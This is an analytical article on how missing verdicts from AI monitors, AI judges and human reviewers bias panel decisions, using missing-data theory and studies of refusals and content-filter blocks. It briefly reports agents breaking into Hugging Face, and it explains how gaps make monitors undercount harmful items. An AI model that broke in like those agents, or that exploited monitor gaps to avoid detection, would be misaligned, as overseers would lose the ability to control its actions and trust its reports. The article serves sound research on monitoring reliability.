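# Missing verdicts in panels of AI monitors, judges and human raters: what abstention and dropout reveal

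## Panels, verdicts and the three kinds of missing data

A panel is a group of reviewers who each judge the same item. The reviewers may be people, AI systems or a mixture. A monitor is an AI system that watches another system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags what looks harmful. A judge is an AI model that scores or labels text, usually another model's output. A verdict is a usable answer from any reviewer, most often "flag" or "pass". A verdict is missing when the panel's operator asks a reviewer for one and gets nothing usable back, because the model declines, the call times out, the output makes no sense, or the reviewer picks "cannot judge" where the form offers it. Missing verdicts matter because panels usually decide on the verdicts they receive, and the missing ones may differ from those.

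One reason to use AI reviewers is the volume of material. When the evaluation group METR investigated the 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it faced about 1,300 agent transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long. It spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models analyse them (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). In routine oversight, it is now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. A detection can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review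 (AISI, 2026, *Technical primer*).

Not every group of reviewers is a panel, and a verdict is missing only if a reviewer was asked for one and didn't give it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a stack of layers: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. If a later layer receives only the items an earlier one passes on, most items never reach it, and the absence of its verdict on those items doesn't count as missing data.

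### Why several reviewers, and how their votes combine

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels of language models in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They pooled the verdicts of three small models from three different developers and compared the result with GPT-4 judging alone. On one question-answering dataset, the panel's agreement with human raters was 0.763 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much. On another dataset one of its members did slightly better alone, but the panel had the smallest spread of errors across the models it graded, partly because models tend to favour their own writing.

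Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models as monitors on 2,904 coding sessions containing planted failures. Averaging different models worked better than averaging repeated calls to one model, because repeated calls cancel a model's noise but not its bias, while different models' biases can partly offset each other. The reference scores came from a pipeline of language models, so the comparison is relative. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found a similar pattern in panels of two to five judges. Bias fell steadily as panels grew, with the largest improvement coming from adding a second judge.

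There is a good reason to doubt that big panels are as strong as they look. The hope behind them goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, by which a majority of independent voters, each better than chance, approaches certainty as the panel grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put nine models from seven families to work on judging how one sentence bears on another, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the standard. The models made the same mistakes on the same items. Kohli measured the damage with the formula

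$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes, and its best single member did about as well as the whole.

Reducing the number of judges in the formula from nine to eight lowers the effective number only from 2.18 to 2.14, so a large panel of similar models loses little information when a vote goes missing at random. The formula does not account for bias, which depends on *which* votes are missing. A missing vote matters more in a small panel. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three judges from three providers and then removed each in turn. Whichever judge was removed, the remaining two disagreed in at least 11.1% of cases, and in every such case the removed judge held the deciding vote.

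Panels usually combine yes-or-no verdicts by majority vote. Verga and colleagues did this for "correct" and "incorrect", but averaged scores from 1 to 5, where three judges often produce no clear majority. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) also averaged the scores of three models, chosen from different companies for diversity. An operator can turn an average into a decision by setting a threshold, such as flagging anything that scores 7 or above on a ten-point severity scale.

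Monitoring often calls for a more sensitive rule. Under what engineers call the OR rule, a single flag from any monitor is enough, but this raises more false alarms. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless requests, and the best-performing pairs under that setting together flagged 1.8%. A compromise is to require a few flags. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' programs and rejected any piece of feedback that at least four models called invalid, a rule they call a minority veto.

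Each of these rules handles blanks in some way, whether or not its designer considered them. Under the OR rule, a blank counts as a pass. Suppose nine of the 14 checkers call a piece of feedback valid, two call it invalid and three return nothing. The veto rule accepts the feedback because only two checkers objected, while a rule that requires ten "valid" votes rejects it. These two rules are nearly equivalent when all 14 checkers vote, but missing votes can make them disagree.

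Other designs use available-vote aggregation, which drops the blank and computes the majority or mean of the remaining verdicts. This is easy to do without noticing. *AbstentionBench* (2025), for instance, filters out every response from its correctness judge other than "correct" or "incorrect" before calculating accuracy. Kohli instead replaced unreadable answers with an arbitrary label, but these made up less than 0.1% of the judgments, so the choice could hardly have affected the results.

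### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

Some notation helps from this point on. For one reviewer and one item:

- *Y* is the would-be verdict, the answer the reviewer would have given had it answered: 1 for a flag, 0 for a pass.
- *R* is 1 if the verdict came back and 0 if it is missing.
- *X* stands for recorded features, meaning anything in the log: a topic label, the item's length, the time of day, the verdicts that other reviewers returned.
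- *T* is the item's true state, 1 if it really is harmful and 0 if not.

*Y* and *T* are different things, because monitors make mistakes. When *R* = 0 the operator sees neither.

The statistician Donald Rubin's 1976 theory of missing data treats every data point as having some chance of being missing. It classifies missing-data problems by what that chance depends on, as Stef van Buuren explains in his textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*.

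If a network fault drops one call in fifty, whatever the call contains, the chance of a gap is unrelated to any data, seen or unseen, and the verdicts are **missing completely at random (MCAR)**. In symbols, P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) is a constant. The surviving verdicts are a random sample of the full set, so the operator loses only precision.

Suppose the model's provider runs a filter that blocks half of all items carrying the recorded topic label "weapons". The missing verdicts are then concentrated in one topic, which probably draws more flags than most. But among items with that label, the blocked ones are no more flag-worthy than the ones that got through. The verdicts are **missing at random (MAR)**, meaning that P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*). Given the recorded data, the chance of a gap doesn't depend on what the verdict would have been. The name is misleading, because the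 gaps can still follow a clear pattern in the recorded data, as they do here with topic.

Finally, a monitor may refuse an item because of the same content it would have flagged. The chance that a verdict is missing then depends on *Y* even after accounting for *X*, and the verdicts are **missing not at random (MNAR)**, also called nonignorable.

Real cases are rarely this clear. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, used Claude as its judge and found that Claude refused to score two of six safety items, whatever the response contained. This resembles the filter example, because whether a score is missing depends on the item, which is recorded, and not on the response. But no response to those two items ever got a score, so there are no scored cases from which to estimate the missing ones. *JudgeSense* (2026) states that missing verdicts from judges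 of sensitive text "are not missing at random", and reports that one judge declined a quarter of its relevance items while another, given identical prompts, declined none. This difference shows that refusal depends on the judge, but not whether it also depends on the verdict the judge would have given.

A gap's category also depends on what data the operator kept. If the operator doesn't store the topic label, the weapons filter produces MNAR gaps, because the monitor would have flagged blocked items more often than others and nothing in the log explains the difference. Something similar happens when refusals depend on an item's real harmfulness, *T*, rather than on the verdict the monitor would have given. A useful monitor flags harmful items more often than harmless ones, so gaps related to *T* will also be related to *Y*.

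A verdict can be missing for reasons other than an objection. A network fault can cause a blank that has nothing to do with the item, and a judge may leave one because it is unsure. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) let its judges return "N/A" when an instruction or response was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. A judge that returns "N/A" on a garbled item is reporting that the item is hard to read, and perhaps nothing about whether it is harmful. Its missing verdict is only whatever it would have picked if forced to choose. Even when verdicts are clearly missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that their absence depends on what they would have been, the missing ones may be mostly objections or mostly approvals. For example, a reviewer that stays silent when it sees nothing wrong leaves out its approvals.

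### When the process behind the gaps can be ignored

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives conditions under which an analyst may leave the cause of the gaps out of the model. For likelihood inference, including Bayesian inference, it is enough that the data are missing at random and that the parameters of the missingness process are "distinct" from the parameters of the data.

The likelihood is the probability of what the analyst observed, viewed as a function of the unknown parameters. Let θ govern the verdicts (how often a monitor flags each kind of item) and φ govern the gaps (how often a filter blocks each kind). The analyst observes the recorded features *x*, the returned verdicts and the pattern *r* of who answered. Because the missing verdicts could have taken any value, the likelihood adds up all the possibilities:

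$$L(\theta,\phi)=\sum_{y_{\text{mis}}} f_\theta(y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}}\mid x)\; g_\phi(r\mid x,y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}})$$

Under MAR the second term, the probability of this pattern of gaps, is the same for every value of the missing verdicts. It can therefore move outside the sum:

$$L(\theta,\phi)= g_\phi(r\mid x,y_{\text{obs}})\;\times\;\sum_{y_{\text{mis}}} f_\theta(y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}}\mid x)$$

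Only the right-hand factor contains θ. The left-hand factor scales the curve up or down without changing its shape or the position of its peak, so an analyst estimating θ can drop it. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) gives the full proof.

Distinctness means that any value of θ can be paired with any value of φ. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) describes this as a joint parameter space that is the direct product of the two separate spaces. Distinctness would fail if, for example, an engineer had tuned the filter to block exactly the share of weapons items that the monitor flags. The number of blocked items would then be evidence about the flag rate, and dropping the left-hand factor would discard that evidence.

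When verdicts are MAR, an analyst can leave the process that removed them out of the model but still has to adjust for the gaps. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 items carry the weapons label. The monitor would flag half of those and 5% of the other 800, which makes 140 flags, or 14%. A filter blocks 100 of the weapons items at random. The remaining 900 verdicts include 90 flags, so the plain average is 10%, which is too low even though the data are MAR. A model with a separate flag rate for each label still estimates 50% and 5%, weights them by 200 and 800 items, and arrives at 14% without any description of the filter. If there is no filter and the monitor instead refuses half of the items it would have flagged, the same model gives about 8.7%, and nothing in the returned verdicts shows that this is wrong.

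Seaman and colleagues caution that Rubin's original condition concerns only the gaps that actually occurred, while confidence intervals and other claims about repeated samples need MAR to hold for every pattern that might have occurred. The two conditions can give different answers for the same data. The statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle once disagreed in print over a dataset with no gaps. Heitjan called it MAR because nothing was missing, and Diggle objected that the chance of a gap had depended on the value. The same puzzle arises when a monitor that refuses items it would flag happens to answer everything on a quiet day. Seaman and colleagues also caution that ignorability, in Rubin's sense, is a property of the model the analyst has assumed, so an analyst can assume MAR without it being true of the monitor.

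### One item, or a rate over many

An operator may want to know whether to block a particular action, which depends on *T* for that item, or may want to know a rate, such as the share of last month's actions that were harmful or that a monitor would have flagged. One missing verdict among 1,000 can change a monitor's flag rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, but if the other two members of a three-member panel disagree, whether the action goes ahead depends on the missing verdict.

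A rate does not require knowing any individual answer. Jain and colleagues wanted the proportion of valid feedback that each of 14 models produced. Their veto rule gets there by deciding every piece of feedback and then counting. Their alternative skips the individual decisions. If a model's feedback is valid with probability *g*, and a checker accepts valid feedback with probability *v*⁺ and rejects invalid feedback with probability *v*⁻, then the checker should accept a share

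$$P = g\,v^{+} + (1-g)(1-v^{-})$$

of that model's output. With human labels for five of the models as calibration, they fitted these quantities to the observed shares for every pairing of model and checker. The largest error in the estimated proportions was 1.2%, against 2.8% for the best veto. The fitted equation gives no ruling on any single piece of feedback, so it would be little use to an operator with a finger on the stop button.

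A flag rate depends on which traces are included in the denominator. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) ran eight monitors over written chains of reasoning and defined the flag rate as the fraction of "valid parsed traces" flagged. For some comparisons across its four test conditions, it kept only the traces on which a monitor had given a valid verdict in all four. This sensibly prevents a change in which traces received valid verdicts from being mistaken for a change in the verdicts themselves. But the result describes only the traces that the monitor could judge in every condition, and it applies to the others only if they are similar.

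## How AI verdicts go missing, and on which items

An AI reviewer's verdict can go missing in five main ways. The model may decline the item, the provider's filter may block the call, the software may be unable to read the answer, the call may fail for technical reasons, or the model may choose a "cannot judge" option. All five leave the panel without that verdict, but they are evidence of different things.

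The causes of missing verdicts are easy to confuse. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, tested four AI models as judges of whether TikTok videos were harmful. In a trial on 300 videos, each supplied as eight still frames plus text, 25 responses failed. Fifteen failed because an account had reached its credit limit, and five were unreadable. Only the other five, which came from providers' content checks, could be read as signs of harmful content.

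### What the software receives

A refusal often looks like a success to software that checks only for errors. The *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* report points out that when Anthropic's Claude refuses a request, the response still carries the HTTP status code 200, which means that the request worked. The refusal shows up instead in a field called "stop_reason", which contains the word "refusal", and typically in an empty answer.

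Providers also use different labels for refusals. *JudgeSense* lists "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for services that use OpenAI's interface, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. Its software recognises them all and keeps the provider's original label with every call. Software that recognised only Anthropic's label would report a refusal rate of zero for every other provider and count their refusals as another kind of failure.

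Some blocks do produce an error. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), the service that passed calls to one of the judges returned a 403 "Forbidden" error. The software recorded this as "ERROR", the same entry it used for unreadable answers and for calls that failed on every attempt, so Young and Moody had to work out the cause afterwards.

A malformed output has the status of a completed response, so software detects the problem only when it looks for a permitted label and finds none. If a model declines in ordinary prose and the provider doesn't flag it, that refusal is also recorded as malformed. *JudgeSense* keeps the raw text of malformed answers, so a researcher can later separate the refusals from the rest, and it never converts an answer to the nearest label.

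Technical failures have their own codes, such as 429 for too many requests and 503 for an unavailable service. The software may also stop waiting for a response and record a timeout. A busy system may skip a check, which may leave no failed call to record.

A judge's "cannot judge" is the easiest missing verdict to identify if the form offers that answer. In *JudgeSense*, five judges answered "UNCLEAR" on a task that asked them to rate a summary from 1 to 5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer four times on a task that asked for "YES" or "NO". The instructions had not offered "UNCLEAR", so the software counted it as malformed, even though such an answer can be an abstention.

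### When the model declines

The most detailed count of refusals comes from *JudgeSense*, which tested whether 25 judges would give the same verdict when the instruction was reworded. In one of its four tasks, judges saw a search query and two passages from a medical collection, and were asked to choose the more relevant passage. Each of the 250 items appeared with the passages in both orders and under two wordings, for a total of 1,000 calls per judge.

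Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the same prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Nearly all the refusals in the study came from Sonnet and Opus on this one task, so refusal depended on the combination of judge and subject. Sonnet still answered most of the items, so a medical subject alone was not enough to make it refuse.

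Counting refusals as malformed outputs would have put Sonnet's rate of format errors at 41.7% of its calls. The correct figure, based only on the 751 calls it did not refuse, is 22.4%, which is still high. When *JudgeSense* compares a judge's answers to two wordings, it counts a malformed answer as a disagreement, because the model completed a response, but it excludes the pair if there was a refusal, because there was no judgment to compare. It does not treat refusal as a third label, since a judge that refused everything would then appear perfectly consistent.

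*JudgeSense* also defines a refusal discordance rate, the share of pairs in which the judge refuses under one wording but not the other. A high rate would mean that phrasing alone often decides whether the judge answers. The published counts allow a rough estimate for Sonnet. Its 1,000 calls form 500 pairs, and the study's worst-case bounds leave 130 of them undetermined. If these are the pairs with at least one refusal, then the 249 refusals removed both verdicts from 119 pairs and one verdict from only 11. The discordance rate would then be about 2%, which would mean that Sonnet's refusals depended far more on the item than on the wording.

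Because of the refusals, the three Claude judges had answered different sets of items, so the researchers compared them again on the 187 items that every judge had answered under both wordings. No estimate moved by more than 0.008. Haiku's result is the most informative because Haiku had answered the items that Sonnet refused. Its consistency was almost the same with or without those items, so they were not unusually unstable, at least for Haiku. But this comparison measures a judge's consistency, not which passage it prefers, and it can't show how Sonnet would have judged the items it refused. A more basic problem, which the researchers also raise, is that if a new wording causes a refusal, the pair drops out and the data no longer include that wording's effect.

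In the Manacá study, Claude refused to score any of the six language models under test on two safety questions. In a separate test with 218 harmful requests, one of these models declined 97.2% and two others declined about 3% or fewer. Claude therefore almost certainly saw both compliant and cautious answers to the two questions, and it declined to score either kind.

This gap went unnoticed for a long time because the software averaged whatever scores it had. The safety average covered four questions, while the reports implied six. When the researchers searched their old logs for the refusal flag, they found the same gap in eight earlier reports. The averages were correct for the questions that had scores, but the reports didn't give the number of scored questions. The researchers changed the software to show that number beside each average and to count the judge's refusals separately. On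 the four remaining questions, the final Manacá model averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a competitor averaged 9.75, a difference that means little with so few questions.

### When a filter blocks the call

A provider's filter can stop an item before the model receives it. Young and Moody had five models from five companies label 6,675 prompts from public collections of harmful requests. Each judge decided whether a prompt asked for working code or for knowledge in words, and three matching votes settled the label. One judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, initially failed on 131 prompts. Retries succeeded on eight, and the other 123 returned a 403 error every time. A harmless test message ("Say OK") went through on the same account in the same period, so neither an outage nor a usage limit explains the failures. Young and Moody conclude that a content filter rejected the prompts before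 they reached the model.

Of the 123 blocked prompts, 115 came from harmful_behaviors, a widely used list of harmful requests. The filter blocked 22.1% of that list. It blocked nothing from four of the eight sources, including one with 1,995 requests presented as legitimate security work and another with 1,377 requests that look like innocent programming tasks. If the filter reacts to openly harmful wording, that would explain part of this pattern. It probably targets harms other than malicious code, though, because it blocked only one of the 473 direct requests for malicious code in another source, RMCBench.

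The missing votes rarely affected the result. On 109 of the 123 prompts the other four judges agreed unanimously, and on ten more they split three to one, so the missing vote could not have changed the label. On the last four they split two to two, and these were the only undecided prompts in the whole collection. The paper states in one passage that none of the four involved a refusal, but its table of votes and its worked examples show that all of them did. They must have, because five votes between two labels cannot tie. One of the tied prompts asks for a video game that rewards violence against minority groups, which could be a request for software or for a design concept.

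An earlier version of the collection shows the same thing on a larger scale. Its panel of five commercial models returned errors more often and left 98 of 3,133 prompts undecided. The new panel labelled 46 of those as code and 52 as knowledge, so by its labels, an operator who had assigned all 98 to either category would have been wrong about half the time.

The judges in this study were not deciding whether a prompt was harmful, so a refusal isn't an objection. The filter still probably removed mostly "knowledge" votes, because the panel labelled 76% of the prompts from harmful_behaviors as knowledge, compared with 29% of the whole collection. The data include each prompt's source, so an analyst can adjust for this difference, as long as the filter blocked prompts of both types equally often within a source.

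Saffari and Pierri's study is closer to monitoring, because their judge had to decide whether content was harmful. They set up TikTok accounts posing as users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge a sample of the videos TikTok showed these accounts. Google's safety filter blocked 64 of about 5,300 calls when the model received still frames and 57 of about 5,300 when it received the full video, or about 1.1% overall.

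The rate was higher for some subjects. When a video came from a search, the search term gives a rough indication of its category. With still frames, the filter blocked:

- about 4.8% of the videos from searches related to nudity
- about 2.6% from searches for sexually suggestive content
- about 0.7% from searches for shocking or graphic content
- about 0.5% from searches related to disordered eating

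Searches related to gambling, dangerous challenges, and alcohol, tobacco or drugs produced few or no blocks. All these rates are based on only 23 blocked videos, because the other 41 had no search term. A search term also may not match what a video shows.

Saffari and Pierri conclude that their harm rates are too low for the most explicit categories. This is plausible, but they had no human labels for the videos blocked in the main study, and one of their results is evidence against it. Italy had the highest rate of harmful videos (35.5%, compared with 28.0% in Sweden and 27.0% in France), and sexually suggestive videos accounted for much of the difference. Yet Italy had the lowest block rate (about 0.7%, compared with 1.2% in Sweden and 1.5% in France). If the filter had blocked whatever the judge would have called harmful, Italy should have had the highest block rate. The filter probably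 reacts to a narrower range of explicit material than the judge does.

The judge's ordinary mistakes were a bigger problem than its missing verdicts. In the 300-video trial, Gemini judged 100 of the videos that human reviewers had labelled harmful, and it missed the harm in 48 of them. The missing verdicts could have changed the reported harm rates by at most one to three percentage points. Users can make Gemini's filter less strict by changing its settings, but Saffari and Pierri consider this appropriate only with formal ethics approval.

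### Malformed answers and failed calls

How often a judge's output is malformed depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. Each medical item in *JudgeSense* came with two wordings, and Sonnet's malformed rate was 32.7% for one and 12.2% for the other. *JudgeSense* notes that two of the wordings used in this task do not tell the judge to reply with only a single letter. The rate also varied by model. On the same task, it was 1.0% for Haiku and zero for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

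One result in *JudgeSense* suggests that formatting problems can depend on the verdict. One task asked judges which of two responses, A or B, was better. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge without a position bias should choose A about half the time. Sonnet's rate was 4.5%. *JudgeSense* attributes this to unreadable output, which made up 43% of Sonnet's answers on this task, and not to a preference for the second position. If that is right, Sonnet's "A" answers were unreadable far more often than its "B" answers, and whether a verdict went missing depended directly on what it would have been, for a purely mechanical reason. The sample is very small, however, because the run stopped after 44 of 260 rows.

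Limits on answer length can also remove verdicts selectively. A judge that explains its reasoning first may reach the limit before it gives a verdict. If judges write longer explanations for difficult items, those items will lose more verdicts. *JudgeSense* gave every judge the same generous limit of 1,024 tokens, but it did not measure how many answers a tighter limit would have cut off.

Ordinary technical failures are the least informative gaps, and retrying removes most of them. Young and Moody's software allowed up to three attempts per call, with waits of 5, 30 and then 120 seconds. A later round of retries turned every timeout, connection failure and overload error into a usable label. Retrying therefore also helps distinguish passing faults, which usually clear, from content filters, which tend to give the same response each time.

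Technical gaps are not always random, though. In Saffari and Pierri's trial, one provider rejected 14 videos because the files were too large. Large files may well differ in content from small ones, for example because the videos are longer. File size is easy to record, so an analyst can at least check whether the rejected videos differ in this way.

When the money for a run runs out, the items still in the queue get no verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, this stopped Sonnet's run after 44 rows and Opus's run on the same task after 170. *JudgeSense* reports no consistency estimate for either run, because both fell below its minimum number of items. If the queue is in random order, the lost items should resemble the others, but if it is sorted by topic or date, a whole topic or period can disappear.

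A missing answer can also corrupt other answers in the same batch. In a side experiment for *JudgeSense*, a model judged items in batches of 50, and one batch came back with eight answers missing. If the software had accepted that batch, it would have attached the answers after the first gap to the wrong items. The researchers rejected the batch and ran it again.

### When a judge chooses not to judge

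A judge's choice to abstain is a useful sign of doubt only if the judge can tell when it lacks the information it needs. *MM-JudgeBias*, the study that offered its judges an "N/A" option, found that many judges are poor at this. It tested 26 models as judges of answers to questions about images. One test replaced the image with a plain black one. A good judge should then lower its score sharply, because it can no longer check the answer.

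The researchers measured the drop in score on a scale from 0 (no drop) to 1 (a fall to the lowest possible score). Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.912. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.192 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.049, so both gave many answers nearly the same score without the image as with it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a judge whose scores barely change when the evidence is removed is unlikely to choose "N/A" when it should.

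Models asked to admit doubt do not always do so. The Manacá researchers instructed an early version of their small model to state clearly when it was unsure of names, dates or numbers, and then asked it four factual questions. It got all four wrong and never expressed doubt. This is only a parallel to judging, since the model was answering questions, and four questions are very few.

An alternative is to infer doubt from how a panel votes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) describes a system from the company Squoosh that predicts the results of A/B tests, which show visitors two versions of a web page to find out which performs better. Gemini 3 Flash examined screenshots of both versions and voted 16 to 20 times on each test. The system named a winner only if the vote margin was large enough, and abstained otherwise.

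| Rule for naming a winner | Share of tests with a prediction | Agreement with the real result (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0.141 |
| Margin of at least 0.6 | 49% | 0.294 |
| Margin of at least 0.8 | 38% | 0.301 |
| Unanimous vote | 25% | 0.268 |

These figures come from 330 past tests. Abstaining on about half of them doubled the agreement, but the predictions remained weak, and stricter rules improved them little further. This suggests that the judge is less reliable on tests where the vote is divided.

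A follow-up on 109 new tests neither confirmed nor refuted the earlier result. The system made only 33 unanimous predictions, and Dooskin had calculated in advance that a reliable answer would need about 140. The kappa for those 33 was −0.100, slightly worse than chance. They were right 75.8% of the time, whereas always choosing the new version of the page would have been right 93.9% of the time. The follow-up does show that a judge can be consistent without being right, since its predictions matched an earlier run's on all 31 tests where both runs made one.

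In Dooskin's system every vote came back, and the operator chose to withhold some of the results. These abstentions can be checked because the log still shows which version the panel would have picked. When a judge itself answers "N/A", the log contains no vote, and the operator can't tell whether the judge was closer to answering "flag" or "pass".

### What a gap indicates about the would-be verdict

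Complete logs show that refusals and blocks cluster on particular sources, subjects and questions, which is strong evidence that they depend on the item. There is much less evidence on whether they also depend on the verdict the judge would have given, after controlling for those recorded features, which would make them MNAR. Testing this directly would require a verdict from the same judge on an item it had refused, for example with the filter switched off, and none of these studies obtained one.

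Other evidence can substitute for a missing verdict, but imperfectly. Young and Moody had four other votes on every blocked prompt, and those votes usually agreed. But Kohli found that models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among four is not proof of how the fifth would have voted. Human labels are better evidence. Saffari and Pierri had them for the videos in their 300-video trial, but Gemini's filter blocked at most six of those videos in any version of the test.

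There is even less evidence on the other routes. A deliberate abstention should indicate a difficult item, one where either verdict was possible, but only if judges recognise difficulty, and the *MM-JudgeBias* results cast doubt on that. Malformed output mostly reflects a poor match between the model and the instruction. The only sign that it can depend on the verdict is Sonnet's shortage of "A" answers in a run of 44 rows. Technical failures give no information about the verdict unless they vary with something like file size or position in the queue, both of which an operator can check in the log.

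The meaning of a refusal also depends on the judge's task. If the task is to pick the more relevant of two medical passages, and each passage appears first half the time, a refusal gives no reason to expect "A" rather than "B". If the task is to score an answer and the question alone triggers the refusal, as in the Manacá study, a missing score is not evidence that the answer is bad. When a monitor looks for harmful content, the material that triggers a refusal is often also a reason to flag the item, so its missing verdicts probably include a larger share of flags than the ones it returned. How much larger is uncertain. The block rate was low in Italy, where Gemini found the most harmful videos, which is a reason not to assume that every refusal is a flag.

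## Why human reviewers fall silent

A human reviewer may stay silent because of the opinion the panel wants to know. A junior member of a safety committee may skip a vote to avoid opposing the chair in public. Someone who depends on a company's goodwill may keep a negative verdict private. Someone reviewing violent videos may close one without rating it because it is too distressing to finish. In each case, the missing verdict would probably have been an objection.

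Reviewers also give no verdict for reasons that have little to do with what they think of the item. They may have too many items to get through, or may not know whether a chemistry answer is right. Workload and ignorance can still vary with an item's length or subject, but an operator can record the length and subject.

These silences are hard to tell apart inside a panel because nobody sees the verdict the reviewer withheld. The evidence is better for stock analysts and legislators, since researchers can check how the company later performed or how the legislator voted on other days.

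### Analysts who stop covering a company

Analysts at brokerage firms rate stocks on a five-step scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". When they stop covering a company, they publish no rating to mark the decision. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, examined whether they stop when their opinion turns bad. Their sample included 523 analysts and 3,774 companies, from a database covering July 1987 to December 1994. They compared the ratings of stocks that analysts had just added, or were about to drop, with ratings of stocks under continuing coverage. Sun and Liu (2010), in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance*, reused the data and published the counts, which give these percentages:

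| Rating | Buy or strong buy | Hold | Sell or strong sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating of a newly added stock | 68.7% | 28.9% | 2.4% |
| Comparison: stocks the analyst already covered | 49.2% | 41.2% | 9.6% |
| Last rating before the analyst dropped the stock | 39.6% | 49.7% | 10.7% |
| Comparison: stocks the analyst went on covering | 56.8% | 35.3% | 7.8% |

Analysts added stocks they liked and dropped stocks they liked less. But only about one in ten dropped stocks had a final rating of "sell", and half had a "hold". Either the analysts were still neutral when they stopped, or their opinion got worse and they never published it.

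Later earnings support the second explanation. Sun and Liu compared dropped stocks with stocks that had the same rating and were still covered. At every rating except "strong sell", the dropped companies had lower returns on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) in the following financial year. So the end of coverage was a sign of bad news beyond what the last rating conveyed. The results for stock returns were mixed.

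Sun and Liu's earnings comparison comes close to showing that ratings were missing not at random (MNAR), because it holds the last recorded opinion fixed. It falls short because profits measure how a company did, and an analyst might have dropped the company for reasons unrelated to its prospects. *Is there life after loss of analyst coverage?* examined 3,219 firms that lost coverage between 1983 and 2004 and found that small, weak and heavily indebted firms were the most likely to lose it. Sun and Liu adjust for industry but not for size or debt, so these recorded features may explain part of the difference in earnings.

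McNichols offered several motives in *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), a release from Stanford Graduate School of Business. An analyst builds a reputation by picking winners. Good news also brings in more trades, because any investor might buy a recommended stock, but only those who already own a stock can act on advice to sell it. Analysts also want to stay on good terms with a company's managers, who supply information and may hire the brokerage's investment bankers.

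Bad ratings were scarce and also slower to appear. The median interval was 98 days between upgrades and 127 days between downgrades. If a panel of such reviewers had a deadline, it would lose more objections than approvals, even if every reviewer meant to answer eventually. The average rating can be too favourable even if every published rating is sincere, because the analysts with the least favourable opinions have stopped publishing.

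### Legislators who miss the vote

Political scientists use recorded votes to estimate a legislator's "ideal point", a position on a scale such as left to right or government to opposition. In the standard one-dimensional model, which *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies* (2022) reviews, the chance that legislator *i* votes yes on motion *j* is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi(\mu_j + \alpha_j\beta_i)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the legislator's position, $\mu_j$ sets the motion's general level of support, and $\alpha_j$ measures how sharply the motion divides the two ends of the scale. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, converts the sum into a probability. Roll-call analysts typically ignore missing votes, in effect assuming that the reasons for them don't matter.

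*No News is News* (Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl, 2015) challenges that assumption. In many legislatures a member answers to "competing principals", such as a party leader and a provincial governor who want different things. Any vote will annoy one of them, so the member stays away.

In an invented example, a deputy disagrees with the party on 30 of 100 motions, votes against it on ten and misses the other 20. The record shows ten dissenting votes out of 80, or 12.5%, so a model that ignores the gaps places the deputy too close to the party. A model that gives each legislator a hidden tendency to abstain, and lets that tendency affect the vote, can move the estimate back towards 30%. But if the deputy instead missed those 20 votes through illness, and would have backed the party on some of them, the same correction could make a fairly loyal member look like a rebel.

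Rosas and colleagues used simulated and real votes to show that modelling a presumed pattern of nonresponse can improve the conclusions considerably. They also warn that goodness of fit can't show which model is right, because two models may fit the recorded votes equally well and differ only about votes that nobody cast. Researchers therefore have to choose a model based on a theory of why members of the particular legislature they are studying stay away.

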